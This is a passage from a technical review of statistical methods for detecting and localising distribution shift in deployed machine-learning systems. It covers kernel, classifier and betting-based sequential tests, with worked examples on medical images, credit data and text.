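- the two sets joined together, after normalising each

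The researchers drew 4,000 images for each side of the comparison and replaced between 5% and 50% of the window with images of patients from one group. They counted a change as detected when the p-value, averaged over ten draws, fell below 0.05. This is a demanding standard, because an average that low usually means that most of the draws were individually below the threshold. The joint representation was usually more sensitive than the autoencoder features alone, and the classifier outputs alone did nearly as well as the joint representation.

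The joint test detected a change when patients aged 18 to 35 replaced 5% of the window. For patients over 65 or hospital inpatients, the share had to be 30%. The researchers could not explain the difference. Their first hypothesis, that rare groups are easier to detect, failed because outpatients are rarer than inpatients but were harder to detect.

The design explains part of this. Replacing a fraction f of the window with a group whose normal share is s raises that share by f(1 − s). Young patients normally made up 6%, so replacing 5% of the window with them raised their share by 4.7 points. Patients over 65 normally made up 62%, so replacing 30% raised theirs by 11 points. The true changes therefore differ by a factor of about 2.4, although the replacement fractions differ by a factor of 6.

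The remaining difference in sensitivity probably depends on how different each group's X-rays look. Replacing 30% of the X-rays with outpatients' would raise the outpatient share by 24 points from its normal 19%, yet the test was less sensitive to outpatients than to inpatients. Inpatients' X-rays often come from portable machines and show tubes and wires, which would make them easier to distinguish. The smallest replacement tested was 5%, so these experiments did not measure a false-alarm rate for comparison.

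Sample size had a large effect. When the researchers added male patients, the p-value fell below 0.05 at 40% replacement with 4,000 images per side, but with 500 images it never fell below 0.1, even at 50% replacement. If half the patients are normally men, a 40% replacement raises their share to 70%, a change of 20 points. Roschewitz and colleagues lowered the share of women in their X-rays by almost as much, and their self-supervised embeddings detected sex shifts 85% of the time with 250 recent images. The datasets and criteria differ, but the large gap suggests that the autoencoder features contain much less information about sex.

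### The first COVID-19 wave

The Ontario X-rays also contain a real shift, caused by the arrival of COVID-19 in March 2020. It brought a pattern of cloudiness in both lungs that had been uncommon before, and patients with other conditions stayed away from hospitals.

The researchers compared samples of 500 images from two 30-day periods with a 30-day gap between them, and moved both periods forward through time. The joint test detected the start and end of the first wave of the epidemic, each with a delay. It detected the end because the reference period had by then moved into the epidemic, so the return to ordinary patients counted as a change. The classifier's average AUC hardly changed during this time.

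The delay probably has two causes. A 30-day window contains mostly older images in the first days of a change. And when too few patients came in to provide 500 images, the researchers lengthened the window until it had enough. This happened when the population was changing fastest. They did not correct for the repeated tests, so some of the low p-values in a series this long could be false alarms.

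With the same 500 images per side, the joint test detected the epidemic but could not detect a large change in the patients' sex. This fits the retinal results, where detecting a visible change in the images took hundreds of photographs and detecting an invisible one took tens of thousands.

### Tables and text

Maia Polo and colleagues compared their log-density-ratio test with others on tabular data. In one simulation, the mean of a single normally distributed feature shifted, with 500 training and 500 test cases from each side. Their test had similar power to a KS test, an MMD test and a classifier test based on accuracy, so the simplest test is a sensible choice for a single column.

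In one study, which shifted the mean of one feature by 0.24 standard deviations, the methods differed once columns of pure noise were added, up to 399 of them. The study's own test lost power slowly and had more power than the accuracy-based test throughout. A distance computed from binned data did far worse, because each added feature multiplies the number of bins. With four features it had no more power than the classifier tests had with 400, and with five there would have been fewer than two cases per bin. A team monitoring whole records should avoid binning combinations of columns.

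They also applied their test to the credit records of a million Brazilians from August 2019 to May 2020, sampling 20,000 people a month. They trained gradient-boosted trees as the domain classifier on the five most important features of a credit-risk model. The shift in the features grew from the start, months before the pandemic, and they attribute this early growth to holidays and to changes in inflation and interest rates. A monitor with thousands of cases a month would therefore have raised alarms in ordinary times, and a fixed reference month would soon have gone out of date. From February 2020, a growing share of the total shift came from changes in who repaid on time, which an input monitor cannot measure.

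The text experiment used 30,000 food reviews with ratings from 0 to 4 and varied the mix of ratings between the two samples. The only model trained was a logistic regression on features from a pretrained multilingual language model. In the largest shift, the lowest rating went from 12% of the reference to 28% of the window. The test detected the changes except when the two mixes were almost the same. Because the language model stays frozen, this design avoids the shortage of training data that hurt the domain classifier on digits and photographs. Sentiment is easy for a language model to classify, however, so a change in writing style or document length may be harder to detect.

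### Matching the test to the expected change

The table pairs each kind of change with a combination that detected it. The entries on class mix and patients' sex also draw on the embedding experiments of Roschewitz and colleagues. The numbers of recent inputs come from experiments that mostly simulated large changes, so they are closer to minimums than to recommendations.

| Expected change | Combination that worked | Recent inputs used | Combination that did poorly |
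|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in acquisition or processing that affects every image | MMD on whitened principal components of the model's features | 200 | MMD on the model's logits |
| A class or disease becomes rarer or more common | KS on class probabilities, or chi-squared on predicted classes | 1,000 | MMD on embeddings |
| More patients whose condition changes the model's predictions | KS on class probabilities | 100 | None clearly |
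| Lower image quality within the accepted range | Domain classifier with a deep network and large images | 500 to train, 500 to test | Deep kernel on reduced images |
| More patients of one sex, with no visible sign | MMD on self-supervised embeddings | 250 to 1,000 | KS on class probabilities |
| Images of a kind absent from the reference | Any of the three methods on retinal photographs | 50 to 200, plus 100 to train a classifier or kernel | None |
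| Images altered to mislead the model | KS on class probabilities | 1,000 | MMD on an untrained encoder |
| Change in one column of a record with many unchanged columns | Domain classifier with a log-ratio statistic | 500 to train, 500 to test | Distance between binned combinations |
| Different mix of opinions or subjects in text | Logistic regression on frozen language-model features | Thousands | None clearly |

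A clinic usually doesn't know which change is coming, and its number of images limits which tests it can use. A clinic that takes 300 retinal photographs a month has too few to train a domain classifier on images every month, but enough for two tests that need no training: KS tests on the grading model's probabilities, and an MMD test on a frozen embedding. It can run each at a level of 0.025, with a Bonferroni correction across the separate probabilities in the KS tests. Every four months it has 1,200 new photographs, enough to train a domain classifier on 600 and test on the other 600. Testing every four months would suit a slow decline in image quality. The classifier would probably still miss a change in the patients' sex ratio, but the clinic can count that directly from its records.

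## Testing a continuous stream

Each test described so far compares one window with one reference sample. A monitor repeats the comparison for as long as the system is in use, so false alarms add up. If a clinic runs a valid test every week at the 0.05 level and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. Weekly tests that share a reference sample are not quite independent, because an unusual reference makes every window look different. The chance of at least one false alarm is then somewhat lower, but the false alarms come in clusters.

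Checking more often makes false alarms more likely. Suppose an analyst adds each day's photographs to a growing window and repeats the test at the 0.05 level every evening. Even if the stream hasn't changed, the p-value will keep moving up and down, and if the analyst continues long enough, it will almost certainly fall below 0.05 at some point.

A Bonferroni correction for 52 weekly tests lowers the level of each test to 0.00096, but it covers only one year. To cover an unlimited number of weeks, the clinic could test week k at 0.05 × 6/(π²k²), because these levels add up to 0.05 over all weeks. The level falls from 0.03 in the first week to 0.00001 in week 52. By then a permutation test needs about 90,000 reshuffles to reach a p-value that small, and only a large change will produce one.

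### Two kinds of guarantee

This scheme limits the probability that the monitor ever raises a false alarm. The alternative is to accept occasional false alarms and control how often they occur, usually measured by the average run length, the expected time until a false alarm when nothing has changed. For independent tests at level α, the average run length is 1/α windows, so the weekly test at 0.05 raises a false alarm every 20 weeks on average. A clinic that tests monthly and accepts an average of one false alarm every five years can test at 1/60, or about 0.017.

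Run lengths vary a lot around their average. A weekly test with an average run length of 20 years still has a 5% chance of a false alarm in its first year. A monitor that raised a false alarm in the first week half of the time, and otherwise after 40 years, would have the same average. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) treats controlling only the average run length as a different problem from controlling false alarms over any chosen period.

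Both guarantees on false alarms lengthen the detection delay, the time from a change to the alarm. *Reproduction of scan B-statistic for kernel change-point detection algorithm* (2024) measures this delay as the expected time to an alarm when the change happens at the very start. Let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and the old distribution, the average evidence of a change that one new case provides. Let ARL be the average run length, the expected number of cases before a false alarm when nothing has changed. According to *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026), the shortest achievable delay for a given ARL is about ln(ARL)/D cases. If D is 0.02, that is 460 cases for an ARL of 10,000 and 690 for an ARL of a million, so making false alarms 100 times rarer lengthens the delay by only half. If the monitor must instead limit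 the probability of ever raising a false alarm, the shortest delay is about ln(T)/D, where T is the number of cases before the change. This delay grows with T because the limit must hold however long the monitor runs.

### Sliding windows

*Scan B-Statistic for Kernel Change-Point Detection* (2015) adapts the MMD to continuous monitoring. The method compares a window of the most recent B₀ observations with N reference blocks of the same length, averages the N estimates of MMD², and divides the average by its standard deviation. It raises an alarm when the result exceeds a threshold b. Each new observation changes only one row and column of each kernel matrix, so the monitor can update the statistic instead of recomputing it.

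A permutation test gives the right threshold for one window, but successive windows share all but one of their observations and the monitor checks every one of them. One way to set b is by simulation:

1. Draw many unchanged streams from held-out reference data.
2. Run the monitor on each stream and record whether it raises an alarm within L steps.
3. If a share p of the streams had an alarm, estimate the average run length as L/(−ln(1 − p)).
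4. Adjust b until the estimate matches the target.

If 95 of 1,000 streams have an alarm within 1,000 steps, the estimated run length is about 10,000 steps. The formula assumes a constant false alarm rate, which is roughly true once the window is full. The held-out pool should be much larger than the window, because otherwise the simulated windows contain repeated photographs, which real windows do not.

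The window length determines which changes the monitor detects quickly. Suppose the monitor tracks the mean of one score with standard deviation 1 and raises an alarm when the window's mean is four standard errors above the mean of a very large reference sample. The table gives the approximate number of cases after the change begins until the window's expected mean crosses that threshold.

| Change | Window of 25 | Window of 100 | Window of 400 |
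|---|---|---|---|
| Jump of 1 standard deviation | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Jump of 0.25 standard deviations | No crossing | No crossing | 320 |
| Steady rise of 1 standard deviation per 1,000 cases | 810 | 450 | 400 |

Short windows suit sudden changes and long ones suit slow changes, but only up to a point. The mean of a short window is too noisy to reveal a small jump, so an alarm then depends on a chance fluctuation. For the steady rise, the delay is shortest with a window of about 250 cases.

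A team can run tests with several window lengths at once if it raises the detection thresholds to allow for the extra tests. Kalinke, Heyden and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy on Exponential Windows for Online Change Detection*, do this efficiently with windows whose lengths grow exponentially. Their method's memory use grows only with the logarithm of the stream's length.

### Cumulative sums

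The cumulative sum method, CUSUM, has no fixed window. It adds up the evidence from each case and returns to zero whenever the total becomes negative:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln(q(xₜ)/p(xₜ)))

Here p and q are the densities before and after the change. The total repeatedly falls back to zero under normal conditions and climbs after a change. *An Evaluation of Real-time Adaptive Sampling Change Point Detection Algorithm using KCUSUM* (2024) explains that this procedure is optimal when both densities are known. Neither is known for photographs, so *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) replaces the log-ratio with a kernel comparison between incoming observations and a database of pre-change observations.

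*Model-Free Change Point Detection for Mixing Processes* (2023) describes a version that takes the stream in blocks. For each block it computes the MMD from the whole reference sample, subtracts a constant Δ, and adds the result to the running total. The subtraction is needed because the biased MMD is above zero even when nothing has changed. For one normally distributed feature, a bandwidth of one standard deviation, blocks of 25 cases and a reference of 1,000, the MMD averages about 0.12 without a change. A mean shift of half a standard deviation raises the average to about 0.24. With Δ = 0.18, the total then climbs by about 0.06 per block and reaches a threshold of 0.3 after five blocks, or 125 cases. A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation raises the average only to about 0.16, so the total keeps falling back, and Δ should therefore be chosen according to the smallest change worth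 detecting.

### Testing by betting

All of these monitors need a threshold calibrated to a particular way of looking at the stream. Shekhar and Ramdas (2021), in *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting*, designed a test that an analyst may check after every observation, with a threshold that needs no calibration. An imaginary gambler bets that the inputs have changed:

1. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1.
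2. Before each pair of inputs arrives, the gambler uses the earlier pairs to choose a function g, with values between −½ and ½, that seems to be larger on recent inputs than on reference inputs. The gambler also chooses a bet size λ.
3. A reference input x and a recent input y arrive, and the gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1 + λ(g(y) − g(x)).
4. The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 at the 0.05 level.

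If the inputs haven't changed, the game is fair, as in the martingale test of Chatterjee and Ramdas, so the expected wealth stays at 1 whatever g and λ the gambler chose.

By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth *ever* reaches 1/α is then at most α. For example, when α is 0.05, the threshold is 20. If many gamblers each stop playing as soon as their wealth reaches 20, their average final wealth is still at most 1 because the game is fair. If more than one in twenty of them held 20 or more, the average would exceed 1. The analyst can therefore check the wealth as often as desired and stop at any time. Statisticians call a running measure of evidence with this property an e-process.

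The test needs no reshuffling. Shekhar and Ramdas prove that it eventually detects any change the gambler's functions can learn. For a kernel version, the expected number of pairs is at most on the order of ln(1/(αΔ))/Δ², where Δ is now the MMD between the two distributions. Halving Δ roughly quadruples this bound, while a much stricter α increases it only moderately.

### Betting on a classifier's guesses

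Podkopaev and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing*, replace the function g with a classifier. At each step, a fair coin flip determines whether the next case comes from the reference or the recent inputs. A domain classifier trained only on earlier cases predicts the source, and the gambler bets on that prediction. The case then joins the training data, so every case is used for both testing and training. The classifier two-sample test described earlier has to set cases aside for training.

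Suppose the classifier is right 60% of the time and the bet size is 0.2. The gambler's wealth grows by a factor of 1.2 after each correct guess and shrinks by a factor of 0.8 after each wrong one. The logarithm of the wealth changes on average by

0.6 × ln(1.2) + 0.4 × ln(0.8) = 0.0201

per case. Since ln(20) is 3.0, the wealth reaches 20 after about 150 cases on average. The standard deviation of that number is about 120, so some streams take several hundred cases. If nothing has changed, the classifier is right half of the time and the logarithm falls by 0.0204 per case, which halves the gambler's wealth every 34 cases.

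A single binomial test has 80% power with 152 held-out cases at this accuracy. After the same number of cases, the bet has raised an alarm in somewhat under two thirds of streams. The bet detects fewer changes by then because it checks after every case, but it continues and will eventually raise an alarm in the remaining streams, while the binomial test has used up its allowed false-alarm probability.

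Betting too much shrinks the wealth even when the classifier is good. With a bet size of 0.5 and a classifier that is right 60% of the time, the logarithm of the wealth falls by an average of 0.034 per case. The best fixed size is twice the accuracy minus one, here 0.2, but nobody knows the accuracy in advance. Podkopaev and Ramdas use an automatic rule, the online Newton step, which starts with no bet and moves the size towards whatever would have increased the wealth more so far, up to a maximum of 0.5. They prove that with the best available classifier, the logarithm of the wealth grows in the long run by at least (accuracy − ½)² per case. That is 0.01 in the example, half the rate of the best fixed bet.

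They also describe a version that weights each guess by the classifier's confidence, which avoids large bets on doubtful cases. In one experiment they compared it with a sequential MMD test on 802 photographs of faces. One sample showed three facial expressions and the other showed three different ones. With enough photographs, both tests detected the difference every time, but the classifier test needed fewer.

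### A classifier trained on known faults

A team with records of past faults can train its classifier before monitoring begins. In *Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) assume labelled examples of normal inputs and of several kinds of change, such as blurred photographs and photographs from a particular new camera. The classifier gives each new input one of these labels, and the gambler bets on whichever label has been most common so far. If that label is "normal", the wealth stays the same. Otherwise, the wealth grows when the label appears again and shrinks when the classifier outputs "normal".

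The method also indicates which fault has occurred. The live inputs need not match the training examples exactly, as long as the classifier gives each kind of input its correct label more often than any other single label. The expected wait is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the gap between the share of inputs given the correct label and the share labelled "normal".

However, this test can miss a partial change entirely. In one experiment, Hsu and Shekhar used photographs of aeroplanes as the normal inputs and photographs of birds as the changed ones. Their network labelled 87% of the aeroplanes and 81% of the birds correctly. If birds made up 30% of the stream, the network would label about 65% of all inputs "aeroplane" and 29% "bird". Because "aeroplane" would still be the most common label, the test would never accumulate evidence of a change. The test therefore suits faults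 that affect most inputs at once. Hsu and Shekhar checked the waiting times by experiment but relied on theory for the false-alarm rate.

### E-detectors

A gambler who starts betting on the first day is slow to detect a change that comes much later. In the example with bets of 0.2, a thousand unchanged cases reduce the wealth to about one billionth. If the classifier then becomes 60% accurate, the gambler needs about 1,000 cases to get back to 1 and another 150 to reach 20. Adapting the bet size reduces the losses, but the gambler still has to recover them.

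The change point is unknown, so *E-detectors* (2022) introduces a monitor that opens a new bet at every case. Each bet starts with a fresh unit of wealth, and the monitor tracks their total (or, in another version, the largest of them). If all the bets use the same return rₜ at time t, the total follows a simple recursion:

Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁)(1 + λrₜ), with M₀ = 0

The monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α. The bet opened at the change has lost nothing on earlier cases, so the alarm comes no later than that bet alone would trigger it. That bet's starting time also gives a rough date for the change, though dating it properly takes a separate analysis.

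In exchange, the guarantee changes from a probability to an average run length, the expected number of cases before a false alarm. The monitor puts one unit per case into a game that is fair if nothing has changed, so the expected total when it stops is at most the expected number of cases seen. The total is at least 1/α at an alarm, so the average run length is at least 1/α. A threshold of 20 therefore guarantees an average of only 20 cases, and guaranteeing 10,000 cases requires a threshold of 10,000. The same argument limits the probability of a false alarm in the first n cases to αn, so false alarms in the first week are rare if that week has far fewer than 1/α cases.

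Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, show that the weights on the bets determine which guarantee holds. For example, the bet opened at case k could start with 1/(k(k + 1)) instead of 1. The starting amounts then add up to 1 over all cases, and with an alarm threshold of 20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The table compares approximate delays, in cases, for the 60% classifier and bets of 0.2.

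| Monitor | Guarantee | Change after 1,000 cases | Change after 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bet from the start, alarm at 20 | At most 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm | 1,160 | 10,300 |
| New bet at each case, shrinking stakes, alarm at 20 | At most 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm | 830 | 1,060 |
| New bet at each case, equal stakes, alarm at 10,000 | Average run length of at least 10,000 cases | 460 | 460 |

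Because the accuracy after the change is also unknown, the review *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) recommends averaging several e-detectors with different bets. The average is itself an e-detector. With four bet sizes, it is always at least a quarter of the largest of the four, so averaging adds at most 70 cases to the delay in the example.

Conformal test martingales are an older family of bets that typically score how unusual each new observation looks compared with the earlier ones. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* proves that the standard versions can be slow to detect a change. If the probability of ever raising a false alarm is limited, their delay can grow in proportion to the time before the change. If the test has a target run length instead, the delay can grow with the square root of that target. A run length 100 times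 longer can then multiply the delay by ten, whereas with the best methods it adds only 4.6/D cases.

### Learning what to monitor

The bets described so far consume one reference input for each bet, or else need labelled examples of the change. A hospital usually has a fixed set of reference cases and one stream. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, adapted e-detectors to this situation for text and images. At each step their basic method works as follows:

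1. Embed the stream so far and estimate the point at which it most probably changed.
2. Train a logistic regression to tell the cases after that point from those before it.
3. Score the next case, and subtract the average score of a calibration set, a fixed sample of m cases from before the change.
4. Use the difference as the return in the recursion for M.

Unlike Shekhar and Ramdas, Zhou and colleagues reuse the whole calibration set for every bet. The classifier must therefore never train on it, for the same reason that training data makes a poor reference. The method also assumes that the cases are independent, the scores are bounded, the calibration cases come from the same distribution as the stream before its change, and the classifiers are not too complex. Zhou and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the average run length is at least 1/α in the limit of a very large calibration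 set.

In another version, a language model proposes yes/no questions about what has changed, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere, and the answers become the classifier's inputs. An ensemble averages this detector with the one based on embeddings. Zhou and colleagues compared these detectors with fixed monitors, which track a score chosen in advance, such as the distance to the centre of the calibration set.

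They used 30 calibration cases throughout and tested three kinds of data:

- **Restaurant reviews.** The share that mention atmosphere rose from 52% to 88%. The language-model version was fastest and the ensemble second.
- **Photographs of birds.** The share with yellow bills rose from 17% to 64%, or in another experiment the share with white crowns from 30% to 95%. The ensemble was fastest and the language-model version second.
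- **Clinical notes.** An AI scribe, software that drafts notes from consultations, received an update in February 2026. The stream consisted of the doctors' edits to the drafts. The ensemble and the embedding version were fastest.

On the clinical notes, every adaptive monitor detected the change much faster than the fixed ones. On the reviews, one fixed monitor tracked an embedding direction defined by sentences about atmosphere. It was slow to detect the change, even though its designers knew what the change would be. Describing a change in words is evidently not a good way to find the embedding direction in which it occurs.

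The experiments are a limited guide to detection delays in deployment. The change came after only 50 cases in the review and bird streams and 100 in the clinical one, so the experiments don't show how a detector behaves after months of normal operation. When a stream ended without an alarm, Zhou and colleagues treated the alarm as having come at the end, 300 cases after the change (150 for the notes), which makes the slowest monitors look faster than they are. The scribe data concern a system's outputs and their correction, not its inputs.

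To check for false alarms, they ran the versions without a language model on 100 unchanged streams per setting and found run lengths consistent with the target or longer. They argue that this result carries over to the language-model version because it uses the same betting code. In simulations with 2,000 unchanged streams per setting, the average run length exceeded the target in nearly every setting, but fell short with 10 calibration cases and a target of 10,000.

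### What a small reference does to the guarantee

Average results over many simulated calibration sets can look good even when many individual monitors fail, and a hospital has only one calibration set. Suppose the detector uses one fixed score with a standard deviation of 0.22, bets of 0.5 and 30 calibration cases. The calibration average typically misses the true mean by about 0.04. If it is 0.04 too low, unchanged cases score 0.04 above it on average, and the detector's wealth grows by about 1.4% per case. The wealth reaches a threshold of 10,000 within several hundred cases, although the inputs have not changed.

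By this calculation, about 38% of calibration sets of 30 cases make the wealth grow steadily. With about 1,300 cases, that share falls to about 2%. The other sets of 30 make false alarms so rare that they pull the average run length far above the target, which would explain why Zhou and colleagues found very long average run lengths with a fixed score. A score that the detector keeps relearning is less affected, because its errors change direction over time and partly cancel. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations with a target of 300, false alarms came at about the same times with 30 calibration cases as with the exact mean. Longer targets leave more time for a small error to compound, so 30 calibration cases are not enough to rely on for a target of one false alarm in 10,000 cases.

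Using each reference case only once avoids the error and keeps the guarantee exact, but a reference set of 2,000 cases then allows only 2,000 bets.

### Correlated streams

The game is also fair only if past cases don't help predict the next one when nothing has changed. Consecutive photographs often break this condition. Suppose a clinic has always taken half of its photographs with camera A and half with camera B, but uses one camera for a whole session of 100 patients. During a session with camera A, a classifier that follows the latest cases can guess "recent" for every photograph from A and "reference" for every one from B. It is then right about all the recent photographs and half of the reference ones, or 75% overall. With bets of 0.5, the wealth grows twentyfold after about 23 guesses, and the monitor raises an alarm about an ordinary session.

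The team can instead bet once per session, comparing the session's average score with the averages of reference sessions. This leaves far fewer bets, although each average is less noisy than a single case. It also requires the sessions to be independent of one another, and a run of sessions with the same camera would break that condition too. The block method in *Model-Free Change Point Detection for Mixing Processes* allows dependence that fades with time, but each block still has to be much longer than the dependence lasts.

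Slow changes that affect everyone, such as a flu season, matter less if the reference is a second live stream. Shekhar and Ramdas prove that their test stays valid when the distribution varies over time, as long as the pairs are independent of one another and the two inputs in each pair are interchangeable. If two hospitals that serve similar patients were paired, a winter rise in chest infections at both would not trigger an alarm, but neither would a software update from a shared supplier that reached both at once. Zhou and colleagues point out that most teams have no such second stream.

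## Finding which inputs changed and when

An alarm shows only that two samples differ. Before acting on it, a clinic needs to know which photographs changed, how they changed and when the change began. A pattern found by searching a set of photographs cannot be tested fairly on the same set, so it is best to set aside the photographs from half of the recent patients before looking at any data and keep them for the final checks.

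### Ranking the cases

A domain classifier gives each recent photograph a probability of being new. Once the classifier's accuracy was better than chance, Rabanser and colleagues sorted the images by this probability and looked at the top ones, which is how they noticed the sixes in MNIST. The images at the bottom, which most resemble the reference, are useful for comparison. Rabanser and colleagues also looked for images whose removal would raise the test's p-value, but found nothing remarkable.

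The photographs to be ranked must be held out from training, as in the test itself. A highly ranked photograph isn't necessarily abnormal. If emergency patients rise from 20% to 40% of cases and the samples are of equal size, even an ideal classifier gives an emergency patient only a 0.4/(0.2 + 0.4) = 67% probability of being new. These patients fill the top of the list though each one is ordinary, so the useful information is what the top cases have in common.

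People can find something in common among almost any thirty photographs. One safeguard is to mix the thirty top-ranked photographs with thirty random ones from the reference set and give them to a reader who doesn't know which are which. If the reader can't describe a difference, the ranking doesn't yet explain the alarm.

Rabanser and colleagues also suggest having someone label the top-ranked images and checking the deployed model's accuracy on them. This requires labels for 0.1% to 1% of the images. In one test, the reference images showed 100 objects from angles of 0 to 175 degrees, and the new images showed them from 180 to 355 degrees. The monitor detected the shift, but the model's accuracy had not dropped. Accuracy on the top-ranked images should not be used as an estimate for the whole window, because the ranking picks the images that differ most from the reference.

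### The witness function

Kernel tests also provide a ranking. At a point t, the witness function described earlier equals the average similarity of t to the reference minus its average similarity to the window. It is negative where the window has proportionally more cases than the reference and positive where it has proportionally fewer.

In an invented example, the reference photographs have brightness 50, 52, 54 and 56, and the recent ones have 50, 54, 62 and 63. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 2, the values are:

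| Brightness t | 50 | 52 | 54 | 56 | 62 | 63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to reference | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average similarity to window | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Witness function | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.28 | −0.47 | −0.47 |

The two bright photographs stand out, and the window has too few photographs between 52 and 56. The witness function averages 0.26 over the reference photographs and −0.12 over the recent ones. The difference, 0.38, is the biased estimate of MMD², so the function divides the test statistic among the individual cases. *Localizing Global Discrepancies* (2026) proves that ranking cases by how much each is expected to change the MMD statistic gives the same order as ranking them by the witness function.

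The same paper shows that the ranking weakens when few cases are new, because the gap between the average contribution of new cases and that of ordinary ones is proportional to the share of new cases in the window. If new cases make up 5% of the window instead of 50%, the gap is a tenth as large.

Bandwidth matters as much here as it does for the test. With a bandwidth of 20, the witness function in the example is almost a straight line, which shows only that recent photographs are brighter on average. In Cheng and Xie's MNIST experiment, the smaller bandwidth also located the extra 1s better than the median heuristic did. Small windows distort the witness function too, because each recent photograph's similarity to itself lowers the function's value at that photograph by 1/4 in the example, compared with 1/200 in a window of 200. It is better to leave out this self-similarity, as the unbiased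 MMD² estimate does.

The witness function has a value at every point, including points in neither sample. *Two-sample Statistics Based on Anisotropic Kernels* (2017) computes it from each sample's average similarity to a set of landmark points, so a new photograph can be scored by comparing it only with the landmarks. The function can also be learned instead of coming from a fixed kernel. *A Witness Two-Sample Test* (2021) learns one on part of the data and uses the rest to test whether its mean differs between the two samples, and *AutoML Two-Sample Test* (2022) treats a binary classifier as a witness function. The two rankings therefore differ mainly in how the analyst obtains the function.

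### Deciding which cases are affected

A ranking has no natural cut-off. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2026), in *Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions*, compute a p-value for each image, under the null hypothesis that the image is equally likely to come from before or after the change. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the pooled images with replacement, and train a model on it to predict "before" or "after".
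2. Take an image left out of that sample, and compare its predicted probability of "before" with those of the other left-out images that really came from before. The p-value is the share that score as low or lower, with 1 added to both counts.
3. Do the same for "after", and keep the smaller p-value.
4. Repeat with many random samples, and take the median for each image.

If 99 left-out images came from before and only one of them scores as low as the image in question, the p-value for "before" is 2/100, so the image probably belongs to a kind that has become more common. A low p-value for "after" suggests that the image belongs to a kind that has become rarer.

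Hinder and colleagues tried the method on embeddings of photographs in which the only change was the direction a fish faced. The two windows had 250 photographs each, and 98 of the 500 showed the fish. With fewer photographs, no method did better than chance. Their method ranked the affected photographs best with decision trees, reaching a median AUC of about 0.90 over 5,000 repetitions. On two easier datasets, with 120 images of which 10 were affected, it did best with small neural networks.

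The p-values are safer to use for ranking images than as error rates. The experiments measured only the ranking. The smaller of two p-values falls below 0.05 more often than either does alone, and a median of dependent p-values generally has to be doubled to be valid. With 60 images per window, about 22 from each are left out each time, so no p-value can be much below 1/23, or 0.04. That is far too large to be significant after correcting for tests on 120 images.

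### Which features changed

If the inputs are columns of a record, the single-feature tests described earlier are the simplest way to find which columns changed. Those tests miss changes in the relations between columns. A domain classifier can detect such changes, and its feature importances suggest which columns it used. A common measure of importance is the drop in held-out AUC after shuffling one column.

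Correlated columns make this measure misleading. Suppose a new camera changes both image width and file size, and either one is enough to identify its photographs. Removing either column and retraining the classifier doesn't reduce its accuracy, because it can use the other. Both columns then have an importance of zero, although both changed. Shuffling a column without retraining usually divides the importance between the two, depending on how the classifier happened to weight them. It also creates impossible records, such as a huge image with a tiny file, on which the classifier's output means little. Shuffling or removing related columns as a group avoids most of these problems.

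Testing individual features on the same data that raised the alarm gives p-values that are too small. Suppose a monitor tests 30 features at an overall level of 0.05 with a Bonferroni correction. Every false alarm is then caused by at least one feature with a p-value below 0.00167, so citing that p-value to confirm the alarm counts the same evidence twice.

The bias also arises when the analyst estimates the date of the change from the data and then compares the features before and after it. Ouerfelli, Arlot and colleagues (2026), in *Post Hoc Inference for Component Attribution in Multivariate Change-Point Detection*, measured it on simulated series of 500 observations with five features. Halfway through, the mean changed in a block of three features, while the other two stayed the same. A kernel method estimated the date, and an MMD permutation test then compared each block before and after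 it. The kernel method picks the date before and after which the five features together differ most, so chance differences in the unchanged block affect which date it picks, and the test then finds the same differences.

Two methods correct for using the same data to estimate the date of the change and to test which blocks changed. The hold-out method estimates the date from the odd-numbered observations and tests the blocks on the even-numbered ones. The grid-based two-sample test (GTST) uses all the data. It calculates a range around the estimated date that should contain the true one, repeats the test with the data split at several points across that range, and attributes the change to a block only if every test rejects. If the true date lies in the range, one of the splits nearly coincides with it, and the test at that split is valid. The probability of attributing the change to an unchanged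 block is therefore at most α₀ + α₁, where α₀ is the chance that the true date lies outside the range and α₁ is the level of each test.

The table gives the rate of false attributions to the unchanged block, then the power to detect the changed one. Each test used a significance level of 0.05.

| Method | Shift of 0.15 | Shift of 0.3 | Shift of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test at the estimated date | 25%, 80% | 10%, 100% | 7%, 100% |
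| Hold-out | 5%, 15% | 5%, 74% | 5%, 97% |
| GTST | 1%, 14% | 3%, 90% | 4%, 100% |
| Test at the true date | 5%, 63% | 6%, 100% | 6%, 100% |

For the smallest shift, the uncorrected test seems more powerful than a test given the true date, which is a sign of the bias. Both corrections lose most of their power for that shift.

These results assume a change in the middle of the series, but an alarm usually comes soon after a change, when there are few new cases. With a shift of 0.3 and only 50 observations on the shorter side, power fell to 22% for hold-out and 3% for GTST, so it may be better to wait for more data than to attribute a change on the day of the alarm. GTST's guarantee also depends on the range of dates. The theoretical range is so wide that Ouerfelli and colleagues replaced a constant of 148 in its formula with 0.15, which they chose by calibration. A team with different data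 would have to calibrate it again.

The blocks must be fixed in advance, for example one block for all the image-file properties and another for all the patient details. With L blocks, the bound becomes α₀ + Lα₁. If the method doesn't attribute the change to any block, either it lacked power or only the relation between blocks changed.

### When the change happened

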